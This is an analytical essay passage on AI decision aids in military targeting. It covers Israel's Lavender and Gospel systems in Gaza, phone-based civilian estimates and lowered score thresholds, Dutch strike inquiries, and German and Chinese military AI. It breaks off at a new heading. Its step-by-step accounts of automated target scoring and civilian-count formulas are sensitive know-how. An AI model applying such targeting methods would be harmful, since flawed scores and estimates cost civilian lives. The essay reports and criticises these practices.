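Before the war, intelligence officers had built a "target bank" of hundreds of militants and locations they had researched in detail. The air force struck much of it within days, 11 officers and officials told the Times. Five officers said many of their colleagues were then encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. This pressure came when most units had little time to build a much longer list of low-ranking fighters.

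The army relied on software to fill the gap. Its Gospel system (*Habsora* in Hebrew) combines data from many sources and suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. Units also used automated tools to find people. One common method compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the system flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them to check whether they had found a wanted man.

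Officers then had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. The most careful method was to hack the target's phone, listen to the people around him and trace the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war they often lacked the time to do this for junior targets. Seventeen soldiers and officials described a simpler calculation that officers routinely used instead:

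1. Divide Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size.
2. Compare phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with the level before the war, to estimate the share of residents still there.
3. Multiply that share by the number of people who lived in the target building before the war.

A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood would therefore count as five people. The method treats a dead phone as a departed resident, although Gaza had frequent power and network failures. It also assumes that everyone who stays is in their own home, but people in a war tend to crowd together.

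A strike in Gaza City on 16 November 2023 shows how large the error could be. The Malaka family's house had 16 residents before the war, and most people had left the neighbourhood. Assuming, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the phones there were still active, the formula would estimate about three people in the house. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. The army said it was trying to destroy a tunnel.

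A limit of 20 does little to restrict civilian deaths if the estimates can be this wrong. An officer who believed the estimate of three had not knowingly accepted 42 deaths. But from November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that the model's estimates were catastrophically inaccurate, and analysts in Israel's air force urged colleagues to use drones to check for civilians. According to internal assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. Continuing to use the model after those warnings is better evidence of a high tolerance for risk than of a mistaken belief in its accuracy. Even after the warnings, officers could not have measured the error, because the army rarely counted the civilians it had killed.

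### Lavender, as its users described it

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) had revealed a program of that name eight months before the Times investigation. The magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, worked with the Hebrew site Local Call and interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They described a process with these steps:

1. Engineers gave the software data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad.
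2. The software learned which features those people shared. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, describes such a system without naming Lavender. Its examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.
3. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target. At its peak the list had 37,000 names.
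5. An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
6. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the man entered his family home.
7. The air force bombed the house, sometimes hours later and without checking that he was still there.

At first officers used Lavender only as an extra tool. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then authorised its widespread use, and the sources said they had to treat its output almost as an order and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence.

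A sample of 300 names would have a random error of only about three percentage points either way, but it is less clear what the sample measured. A link to Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing, since Hamas also employed police officers and civil defence workers. A man who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included such people, which would have taught it to look for civilians' patterns of communication. A correct name could also lead to the wrong person if the militant had given his phone to a son or brother. A senior officer identified as B. said this happened often and accounted for most of the mistakes.

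The 90 per cent figure also applied only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample, and the threshold kept changing. B. said that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets, and that on days without enough high-scoring names "we attacked at a lower threshold". The software then began to flag police and civil defence workers. As expected at a lower threshold, the added names were wrong more often than those already on the list. At 90 per cent accuracy, 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong, and the real number was probably higher if the list grew that long because officers had lowered the threshold.

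Another source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system one day because the number of attacks had fallen. The source didn't need approval from anyone senior, and later thought it had been a serious decision for someone at that level to make.

B. defended the software by saying that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument has some merit, because grief does not affect a software score, and a grieving analyst without the software might have approved worse targets. But people chose the threshold, and by B.'s account they lowered it when their superiors wanted more strikes. B. also said the machine's coldness "made it easier", which may have been part of the problem.

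The army's limit on civilian harm probably led to more deaths than Lavender's errors, which have received most of the attention. Suppose the army strikes 100 homes, each to kill one man Lavender has identified. Lavender is wrong about ten of the men, and five bystanders die in each home, a quarter of what the order of 7 October allowed. The strikes kill 510 civilians, of whom 60 die because of mistaken identity: the ten men and the 50 bystanders with them. The other 450 were with men Lavender had identified correctly, so perfect accuracy would not have prevented their deaths.

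### The army's denials

The IDF rejects this account of Lavender. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Its regulations require a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification. A separate commander then decides whether to strike. Under the same rules, neither Lavender nor Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF argues that both tools reduce mistakes because they help analysts find the most relevant and recent information.

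The IDF also denies that it approved civilian deaths by category. It told The Guardian, which published the +972 findings, that officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, and do not attack when the harm would be excessive. It said that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

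Much of this concerns what the regulations permit, while the officers described what their units did. Both accounts can be true if units ignored the regulations under pressure. The fixed limit of 20 is also compatible with individual assessment if officers treated it as a maximum and weighed each strike below it, but one of +972's sources, who served in a targeting room, said they did not.

The dispute over the word "database" is partly about wording, because a database can contain a score for every person. But the army also denied, in its reply to The Guardian, using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with footage +972 obtained of a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants.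 "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions and that the army first used the tool in May 2021. He did not call it Lavender, so the lecture does not prove that officers used it as +972's sources claim, but it shows that the army had built a tool of this kind.

The sources were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that the army used AI more for speed than accuracy, but that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems.

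### Where the two investigations agree

| | Sources in +972 | Sources in the Times | The army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm limit for a junior target | 15 or 20 at first, then five after a week, then higher again | 20 from 7 October, 10 without special permission from 5 November | The rules changed, but officers assessed each strike individually |
| What Lavender is | AI that scores people | A database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses | A database that cross-references intelligence |
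| Human check | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Varied by unit, from hearing a man discuss his role in Hamas to finding his name in Lavender | An analyst examined every target independently |
| Estimate of civilians | Pre-war residents, reduced by the share who had left | The same, based on phone use | A variety of methods |
| Pressure for targets | Superiors shouted for more | Many officers were encouraged to propose a set number each day | No specific reply |

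The evidence is strongest for the higher limit on civilian harm. The Times reporters confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October. Both investigations also reported the poor civilian estimates and the demand for more targets, though some of the same officers may have spoken to both.

+972 and the Times differ most over how widely units relied on Lavender. +972's sources describe a policy for the whole army. The Times found that practice varied between units, and only three officers said that a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm that someone was a militant. The army told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The Times account seems more likely because it is based on many more people from different units and is consistent with what +972's six sources saw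 in their own units.

The sources in the +972 account also disagree about timing. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. But others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only after about two weeks, and that the tracking systems came to include everyone on them a few weeks later. If the first officer was right about the whole army, it had much less time to do harm with Lavender than the headline figure of 37,000 suggests. But that officer may have known about only part of the campaign.

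### Threat, anger or politics

The army's explanation is that it faced an existential threat. A senior officer told the Times that on 7 October Israel's leaders feared an invasion by Hamas's allies in Lebanon while Hamas fighters were still inside the country. The political explanation is that the army was responding to public anger, its own shame and leaders who demanded action. All three tests for political causes are hard to apply here.

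The attack was both the battlefield event and the political shock, so the timing does little to separate their effects. It does rule out some political explanations. The army issued its order at 1 p.m., when the war's first cabinet meeting began, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Ignore them’* (2025), which relays minutes broadcast by Israel's Channel 12. Ministers could not have debated the order at that meeting before the army issued it, and the public had had no time to demand anything. Commanders could still have anticipated what their leaders and the public would want. Netanyahu had already ordered the killing of Hamas's leaders in a call that morning.

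The military leadership issued the order and spoke in the same tone as ministers, so it is not clear that politicians imposed the change on reluctant officers. Defence Minister Yoav Gallant told the 1 p.m. meeting that "every legal target in Gaza will be attacked". At 6 p.m. the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told a wider meeting, "Our response won't be proportional either." Halevi may have meant the scale of the campaign, not the legal rule that applies to each strike. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF, Gallant*, the two men later claimed they had pushed a hesitant cabinet into a deep ground invasion. They made this claim while ministers were criticising their conduct of the war, so they had a reason to present themselves as bolder than the cabinet.

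The best evidence of pressure from an elected leader is Netanyahu's reported demand for more strikes. Ynet's *How ceasefire talks and coalition politics shaped Israel’s war strategy* summarises a 2025 New York Times investigation in which Netanyahu was told that the air force had hit 1,000 targets and replied, "1,000? I want 5,000." In Barnea's version, which Anzalone relays, the army was hitting 1,500 targets a day when Netanyahu reportedly banged on the table on 9 October and demanded to know why it was not 5,000. Told that the army lacked the intelligence for so many strikes, he replied, "I'm not interested in targets." The two versions may be garbled accounts of one conversation, and The Media Line reported that Netanyahu disputes the Times investigation. If either version is accurate, the prime minister was demanding a visible result, a high number of strikes, without regard to what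 the bombs would hit.

If Barnea's date is right, this demand came too late to explain the 7 October order. It could help explain why the army dropped the daily cap on 10 October and why superiors then shouted for more targets. No published document connects the demand to either, and the army would have run short of targets at that pace even if Netanyahu had said nothing.

The reversal test is more informative, because the army began to tighten its rules in November although the public had not become more cautious. Later in the war, 66 per cent of Israelis rejected American calls to reduce the heavy bombing, according to Israel Today's *Most Israelis oppose US demand to weaken Gaza fight*. The army evidently could tighten its rules against the wishes of most voters. Other reasons given in the investigations for the change include political pressure from outside Israel, both American pressure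 and a global outcry, and the need to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

But the army tightened the rules only partly. In December 2024, mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer, whereas many strikes in earlier wars had been allowed only if no civilians were expected to be endangered. By then, the rule could no longer be explained by the fear felt on the afternoon of 7 October, when Hamas fighters were inside Israeli towns and Israel expected a second invasion from the north. The army also cited Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians, but both existed in earlier wars, when the rules were stricter.

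Supporters of the army have a better argument, which is that Israel's goal changed. In earlier rounds of fighting Israel wanted to deter Hamas, and killing one junior fighter did little to achieve that. After 7 October it wanted to destroy Hamas as a fighting force, so each fighter's death brought it closer to its goal, and the law lets a commander accept more civilian harm for a larger military advantage. This would justify some increase in the limit. It does less to explain why the same limit applied to fighters of every rank, or why the army made warnings optional before strikes on buildings, since a building will still be there after a warning. However, warnings do let the fighters inside escape, and giving them takes time and aircraft.

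Anger inside the army is well documented, but it fits neither explanation neatly. Five senior officers independently used the same Hebrew slang phrase to describe the mood to the Times: *harbu darbu*, which means attacking without restraint. Sources in +972 spoke of revenge and of "hysteria in the professional ranks", though one stressed that nobody had told them explicitly that revenge was the goal. Grief for friends is different from pressure by voters or ministers, but in a small country with a conscript army, the soldiers in a targeting room and the public outside are largely the same people. Several of +972's sources were reservists or new arrivals called up after the attack.

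The dispute over who was to blame for 7 October gave politicians a further motive to look aggressive. In January 2024 ministers allied with Netanyahu attacked Halevi at a cabinet meeting over his plan to investigate the army's failures. Ziv (2024), in *Netanyahu's war with the generals*, sees this as part of a campaign to shift responsibility onto the army. This pressure may have made generals less willing to appear soft, but the army tightened its rules again later that month.

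The attack prompted the army to loosen its rules quickly, and there is no sign that anyone had to force it to. Elected leaders then asked for more strikes, and most Jewish voters would have supported them. Fear and anger were both reasons to loosen the rules on the first day, so the rules alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. Drafts of the 1 p.m. order, the legal advice on it and records of that morning's calls might separate the two, but some of that evidence may not exist, since Netanyahu reportedly ordered that some meetings go unrecorded.

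### What AI added

An academic comparison of Israel's targeting systems with the American Project Maven concludes that AI amplifies existing pressures, such as the intensity of the conflict, institutional culture and the sense of threat, but does not by itself weaken democratic control over war. It finds that Americans emphasised procedure and oversight, while Israelis reportedly put speed first and tolerated more error. Both countries had similar technology, so something else must explain the difference.

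The order of events in Gaza fits this view. The army decided on 7 October that it could bomb junior fighters in their homes, and approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks later. Lavender did not make the army want to strike tens of thousands of people, but the army would have struggled to do so without it, because in earlier wars officers had to research each human target individually and could manage only a few dozen.

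It is less certain that the army would have dropped fewer bombs without AI. If Netanyahu really told the army to "take down houses" when it ran out of intelligence, without AI it might have bombed with no target list. One of +972's sources called the junior fighters "garbage targets" but still considered them more ethical targets than the evacuated tower blocks that the air force destroyed for deterrence. A poor decision aid can be better than indiscriminate bombing, but it is clearly worse than the slow research the army did before the war, which the October order had made impractical for a list of this size.

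The contrast with the United States also needs caution, because the evidence about Americans came largely from official statements and the evidence about Israelis from anonymous insiders with complaints. American forces were also not fighting a war of this intensity during Maven's early years. They were in the opening strikes on Iran in 2026, and officials then described senior officers who bypassed warnings about old intelligence because they were in a hurry. That looks more like the Israeli account than the earlier American one, and it strengthens the idea that pressure matters more than national habits.

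### Evidence and inquiries since 2025

Halevi, who commanded the army for the first 17 months of the war and stepped down in March 2025, said later that year that Israel "took the gloves off from the first minute", according to a recording quoted by Middle East Eye. *‘We Took the Gloves Off’* (Borger, 2025), published in The Guardian, reported that he also confirmed that the war had killed or injured more than 200,000 Palestinians, and said that legal advice had "not once" restricted him. Military lawyers therefore do not seem to have stopped him from doing anything he wanted to do. Halevi also insisted that the army obeys international law, so he may have meant that he never proposed anything the lawyers thought illegal, but they may instead have felt unable to object.

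Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 per cent of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians, or about five for every fighter. That figure would be too high if many fighters died without the army identifying them. But a ratio of five to one is well within what the order of 7 October permitted, so the army could have reached it without breaking the order.

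Accountability for individual strikes has been much slower. When the Times published its investigation in December 2024, the army said that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of them. Only two officers were known to have lost their posts over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and nobody had been charged. Israel was also defending itself against a genocide accusation at the International Court of Justice. That case could expose targeting records, but its central question is what Israel intended, and a threshold is at most indirect evidence of intent. The State Comptroller, Israel's government auditor, has questioned Netanyahu about security meetings in the days before the attack, The Jerusalem Post reported. That inquiry concerns Israel's failure to prevent the massacre, which was also the cause of most of the public anger.

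Microsoft restricted some of the army's access to its services in 2025, but this did not change the army's own rules. In its account of Gospel and Lavender, last updated on 19 October 2026, the army still says that the reports about them are "completely false" and that its regulations do not let any technology identify targets in place of a person. It gives no error rate for either tool and does not say how long an analyst spends on each name.

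## Political pressure for caution: the Netherlands, Germany and China

Public anger after a failure can also make a military more careful. In the Netherlands, details of a 2015 air strike in Iraq came out in 2019 and set off a long dispute in parliament. The strike changed how Dutch forces approve and investigate attacks. It predates AI targeting software, but the Dutch officers had a problem familiar to users of decision aids, because they received a target from a source they trusted and could do little to check it.

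### A target the Dutch could not check

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija where Islamic State made car bombs. Planners knew the site held explosives, but not the amount. A second explosion wrecked buildings far outside the expected area and killed at least 70 civilians.

An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on the strike in January 2025. The Dutch cabinet's reply, *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), sets out the commission's findings. The Dutch relied entirely on American intelligence, and their team at the coalition's air headquarters had too few staff to assess it independently. The team included "red card holders", officers who could stop a strike that broke national rules. These officers had the attack moved from 9 p.m. to just before midnight, when fewer people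 would be on the streets. They had no way of knowing that the main danger was the amount of explosive in the building.

Political pressure helped create this weakness. In 2014 many Dutch people felt threatened by Islamic State, and the armed forces told soldiers not to travel in uniform. Dutch jets arrived about a month after President Obama appealed for coalition partners. Because the cabinet wanted to join quickly, the Netherlands started flying before it had filled all the posts it needed in the targeting process. The cabinet admitted in 2025 that this had involved more risk than necessary. The commission did not conclude that a full team would have prevented the deaths.

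### Anger about the strike and anger about the secrecy

The government gave parliament false and incomplete information in 2015 and gave a full account only in November 2019, after Dutch journalists had identified the strike. The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, apologised. According to an addendum by Sorgdrager's commission, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, the newspaper de Volkskrant ran an article about missing video of the damage two months after the commission's report. The ministry had told the commission that the video no longer existed, but found it in its own archives within days of the article.

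A separate inquiry found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden the footage, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter of 13 February. But the reopened commission established that the defence minister and senior officials had watched a compilation containing parts of the footage on 9 June 2015. It concluded that anyone in the room must have realised that civilian deaths were almost certain, and that the ministry had obstructed parliamentary oversight to an unacceptable degree.

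In the debate recorded as the Dutch parliament's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*, Kati Piri of the left-wing PRO said the facts would justify a motion of no confidence, but doubted it would be useful eleven years and six ministers later. The Socialist Party and DENK demanded money for individual victims. On the right, Annabel Nanninga of JA21 complained of a "permanent national guilt obsession" and wanted politicians to stand behind the pilots. The radical-right PVV blamed Islamic State for the deaths and argued that the strike had saved more lives than it took, but it was as scathing as the left about the ministry's failure to find its own video.

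Parties across parliament were therefore angry about the secrecy, but they disagreed about whether Dutch forces had taken too much risk with civilians' lives. This gave ministers a stronger reason to improve disclosure than to accept less risk in future strikes.

### What changed after Hawija

Many of the reforms concern disclosure. The ministry must tell parliament within a week when it opens an internal investigation into possible civilian deaths. A June 2023 instruction requires investigators to establish the civilian harm as well as they can and to inform the public prosecutor at once. Since late 2024, people outside the ministry have been able to report suspected deaths online.

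Under one Dutch reform, a National Approval Authority must consent to each strike, replacing the red card holder, who could only stop one. A strike therefore no longer goes ahead by default if nobody acts. The authority works with a team that must include at least a lawyer and an intelligence specialist. Dutch forces first used such a team in 2018, during their second deployment against Islamic State, and the government has promised one for relevant future missions.

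A second strike has led to another promised limit. On 22 March 2016 a Dutch F-16 bombed a building at the University of Mosul that the coalition had listed as an Islamic State headquarters. The building was probably housing, and the bomb probably killed seven civilians from two families, who had come back to move their belongings, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter of 25 March. The intelligence was 50 days old, which broke no rule because it was within the coalition's limit.

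The ministry will now set a maximum age for intelligence before each mission. It expects to distinguish between targets that are military by nature and those that are military only because of how someone uses them, since use changes faster. An ammunition bunker will probably still be a bunker after two months, but a university building may have new occupants. Software can apply this kind of limit automatically. If the Americans had enforced one, it might have held back the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

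But Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that numerical limits and AI tools can turn a commander's judgement about civilian harm into a calculation. The Mosul intelligence had passed a numerical test, which may have made it look sounder than it was.

### Which Dutch rules bind decision aids

The Netherlands has done more than most countries to promote responsible military AI. It launched the REAIM summits on the subject in 2023 and has chaired the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Few of the resulting documents bind anyone, and the rules that do bind the Dutch forces were mostly written for strikes in general:

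| Rule or document | Status | What it means for a decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Binding | Commanders must take precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm, with or without software |
| Investigation instruction of 2023 | Binding within the ministry | Possible civilian deaths must be investigated, whatever tools the staff used |
| National Approval Authority | Promised for relevant missions | A person must consent to each strike |
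| Maximum age of intelligence | Promised, to be set for each mission | Could exclude outdated targets |
| Safeguards for Palantir software | In force | Restrict the supplier's staff and access to data |
| Testing of AI before operational use | Announced, with methods still under study | Could reveal error rates |
| NATO's principles and the REAIM documents | Political statements | Ask for reliability and human responsibility, without setting figures |

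None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. The entry on testing comes from *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini* (Jagtenberg, El Boujdaini and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026), in which the Dutch government told two members of parliament that it would take technical measures to validate the output of AI models, for example in simulations, before using the models in operations. The government was still studying how to verify military AI, although the Dutch armed forces already used Palantir's software.

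In June 2026 an MP raised a different concern about that software, asking about a news report that Palantir could access the ministry's secret data. In reply, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026) listed three safeguards. Only screened Palantir employees with Dutch nationality may enter the network, the data stay in a Dutch private cloud, and the company's staff see only metadata and take no part in operations. The ministry plans to phase out the software once a European system is ready, which it expects from mid-2028. It says decision aids are an "operational necessity" until then.

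These measures protect Dutch secrets from an American company, but they would not stop a Dutch officer from accepting a wrong target. When asked what risks Palantir posed to the armed forces and the police, the Dutch government (2026) again named sovereignty. Boswijk (2026), the state secretary for defence, mentioned a wider package of operational, contractual, technical and organisational safeguards in *Schriftelijke beantwoording vragen commissiedebat materieel van 3 juni 2026*. He did not describe them, so some may concern accuracy.

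At the REAIM summit in February 2026, Dutch defence minister Brekelmans warned that AI can misidentify targets, but added that regulation "must be practical" (*Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, 2026). Two months earlier, the Dutch government had told parliament that the country must not fall behind in the competition for military AI (*Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025). Only 35 of the 85 countries attending the summit endorsed its final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

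Decision aids also attract less suspicion than autonomous weapons. Dorsey observes that many people think the aids' errors are harmless because a person is supposed to catch them. Hawija is a good argument against that view, since the Dutch had people who could refuse approval but had not given them the means to judge what they were approving.

### Germany's long argument about armed drones

Germany argued for almost ten years about whether to arm its drones. Thomas de Maizière, the defence minister, supported arming them in 2012, but many Germans associated armed drones with America's secret killings in Pakistan and Yemen. The Social Democrats (SPD), who governed with the Christian Democrats from 2013, repeatedly put off a decision. In 2018 parliament agreed to lease the Israeli Heron TP, which can carry missiles, but not to buy the missiles.

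Supporters argued that an armed drone circling over a patrol could protect German soldiers. They often cited the Good Friday battle near Kunduz in 2010, in which three German soldiers died. Opponents feared that a weapon that put no pilot in danger would make governments more willing to use force. In December 2020 the SPD's co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, blocked the missiles again, saying that only a very thin line separated protecting soldiers from killing by joystick. The party's defence spokesman resigned from the post in protest.

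Party leaders imposed the delay over the objections of the defence ministry and their own specialist, while German soldiers were serving in Afghanistan and Mali.

The SPD changed its position before Russia invaded Ukraine, although accounts of the reversal usually credit the invasion. In November 2021, three months before the invasion, the party presented a coalition agreement with the Greens and the Free Democrats that allowed armed drones. The war removed the remaining opposition. Chancellor Olaf Scholz confirmed the plan in a speech three days after the invasion, and parliamentary committees approved 140 missiles in April 2022.

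The dispute delayed armed drones and also led to limits on their use. The 2021 agreement made them subject to binding and transparent conditions and ruled out killings outside the law, the use that had alarmed the public most. The conditions are easy to keep while Germany is not fighting a war like the one in Afghanistan, so nobody yet knows how firmly a government would hold to them in such a war.

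Later purchases met far less resistance. The German army began planning for loitering munitions, drones that crash into their targets, in September 2024. It bought its first few hundred in 2025, while testing and training were still under way. Parliament, which must approve large contracts, cleared full-scale procurement in February 2026, 17 months after planning began. The head of the army, Christian Freuding, called the pace "unusually fast", according to Euronews (2026).

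### Germany chooses its command software

The same urgency has now led Germany to look for decision aids. Freuding told Reuters reporter Siebold that Ukrainian software uses four years of war data to work out how the enemy behaved in similar situations and recommend countermeasures. He wants similar tools to help German commanders decide faster.

The German armed forces are evaluating 30 AI tools, most from German companies. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the military's cyber command, hopes for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). In April he ruled out Palantir's Maven for now. European resistance to Palantir rests largely on fear of depending on the United States, whose president has repeatedly threatened to leave NATO.

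This is distrust of a supplier, not necessarily of AI. In July 2026 Germany and France promised to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting from the French system Arcadia (Stanciuc, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, 2026). In November the German company Helsing presented Clarity, a platform of AI agents that finds targets and assigns weapons to them (hartpunkt, *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor*, 2026). Other European ministries are also looking for ways to limit their dependence on Palantir (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, 2026).

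Turning down Maven could even increase the risk of error. Some officials concede that Europe has no exact equivalent with the same scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. A newer product may be less accurate, and a government hurrying to replace an American product may test the new one less. However, a comparison of 30 tools gives Germany a good chance to measure their error rates before it commits. Distrust of an American company has therefore given Germany time, but the delay would reflect caution about mistakes only if Germany used it for testing.

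### China wants both speed and control

China's leaders face no competitive elections, so domestic pressure on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes mainly from the Communist Party, which the army formally serves. The Party wants the PLA to modernise quickly. Xi Jinping has set goals for the PLA's centenary in 2027 and called in 2022 for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat capabilities. The Party also wants close control of the army, so political commissars share authority with commanders and Party committees make important decisions collectively.

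A decision aid could serve both aims. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, described how Xi and the army's press have long complained of "five incapables": some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Leaders who think this of their officers have reason to want software that advises those officers. Headquarters could also use the software to watch distant commanders.

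An AI decision aid can weaken the Chinese Communist Party's control of the military if nobody understands its advice. A political commissar can ask an officer why he recommends an attack, but cannot get a useful explanation of a neural network's recommendation. If the advice is wrong, the Party also has to decide whether to blame the commander, the engineers or the officials who bought the software.

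The Party's anti-corruption campaign makes it dangerous for Chinese officers to approve new systems. In 2023 the PLA opened an inquiry into equipment purchases going back to 2017. The Party expelled two former defence ministers in 2024, and in January 2026 the authorities placed Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, under investigation. An officer who approves a faulty system may have to answer for it later, but one who delays a system may seem to be resisting Xi's programme. Officers are therefore likely to show enthusiasm in public while remaining cautious in private, though outsiders can rarely see that caution.

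### What Chinese writers and contracts reveal

Chinese specialists openly discuss unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried about poor military data, weak networks and sensors, inadequate testing, and systems that commanders could not understand or trust. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data of its own for training software. Commentators in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, also insist that AI should assist commanders and leave decisions to people.

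Few of these Chinese writers want to stop pursuing military AI. They mostly treat unreliability as an obstacle to "intelligentised" warfare, much as American officers do when they ask for better testing. When a Chinese author demands human control, the aim may be to protect civilians, to avoid losing a battle, to keep the Party in charge, or all three.

The PLA's purchases suggest that it is moving quickly to adopt AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET, found 343 AI contracts among Chinese military purchasing records from eight months of 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by another CSET team, counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards for 2023 and 2024. The two studies used different methods, so the figures do not measure growth, but they show that the PLA kept buying AI while its experts were listing problems. In October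 2025 Reuters reported that researchers in Xi'an had used the Chinese model DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers said the job would take human planners 48 hours, but this comparison does not show how accurate the assessments were.

Public records leave out secret contracts, and a contract does not prove that a unit uses the software. Official journals will not publish articles that blame the Party for rushing. No threshold or civilian harm limit for a Chinese decision aid is publicly known, so the evidence can show that Chinese experts worry about unreliable advice, but not that the PLA accepts less risk because of that worry.

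### What turns pressure towards caution

A nearby threat usually made these governments move faster. The Dutch cabinet hurried in 2014, when Islamic State frightened people at home, and tightened its rules after the danger receded. Germany hesitated while its soldiers were fighting far away, and moved quickly once Russia invaded a country much closer to home. The SPD's change of position before the invasion is an exception, and shows that coalition bargaining can matter too. China fits this pattern less well because its leaders set deadlines for modernisation without a war.

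The kind of safeguard a government adopts depends largely on what it might be blamed for. After Dutch ministers got into trouble for misleading parliament, they produced rules on disclosure. When MPs complained about Palantir's access to secrets, the ministry restricted that access. SPD leaders did not want voters to associate them with America's secret killings, so they ruled out such killings. A German minister and the country's top soldier also lost their posts over the 2009 German air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in both cases because information about the strike was withheld. Neither country has had a comparable scandal over how many false targets a piece of software produced, which may be why neither has a public limit on them.

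Blame also explains much of the contrast with Israel. Israeli and Dutch forces both failed disastrously, but Israelis blamed their military for not protecting them, which is a reason to strike more. Dutch politicians blamed theirs for killing foreigners and concealing it, which is a reason to check more. In China, officers answer to the Party, so blame will encourage caution only about errors the Party cares about.

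The people harmed had no vote in any of these countries. The Mosul strike shows how much the Iraqis depended on others to speak for them. Airwars reported the deaths to US Central Command in 2017, but the Americans judged the report not credible and did not tell the Dutch. In 2023 Dutch journalists took up the case, and the Dutch ministry interviewed Iraqi witnesses, visited the site, accepted that the dead were civilians and offered their families money. The ministry sent its new findings to Central Command, which stood by its verdict in September 2025 without explaining why.

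The Dutch had more reason to look closely, since one of their own pilots had dropped the bomb. But they had also been punished for years for not looking closely at Hawija. Even that pressure had limits. In the 2026 debate, MPs pointed out that the ministry had never consulted records of Hawija's victims held by an office in Iraq, and that individual survivors had still received nothing.

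## Whether the human check holds

Governments that face criticism over AI targeting usually answer that a person decides. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote on X on 11 March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by CSET). The New York Times reported the same day that American forces had probably hit the school in Minab. The Israeli army says much the same as Cooper about Gaza. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the technology made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

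A human check is reassuring only if the person would stop a bad recommendation. At Hawija, the Dutch officers could refuse a target but had no means of judging it. An officer who uses a decision aid may be able to judge its recommendations and still trust the software too much or too little. Researchers have begun to test soldiers for both mistakes.

### Two opposite mistakes

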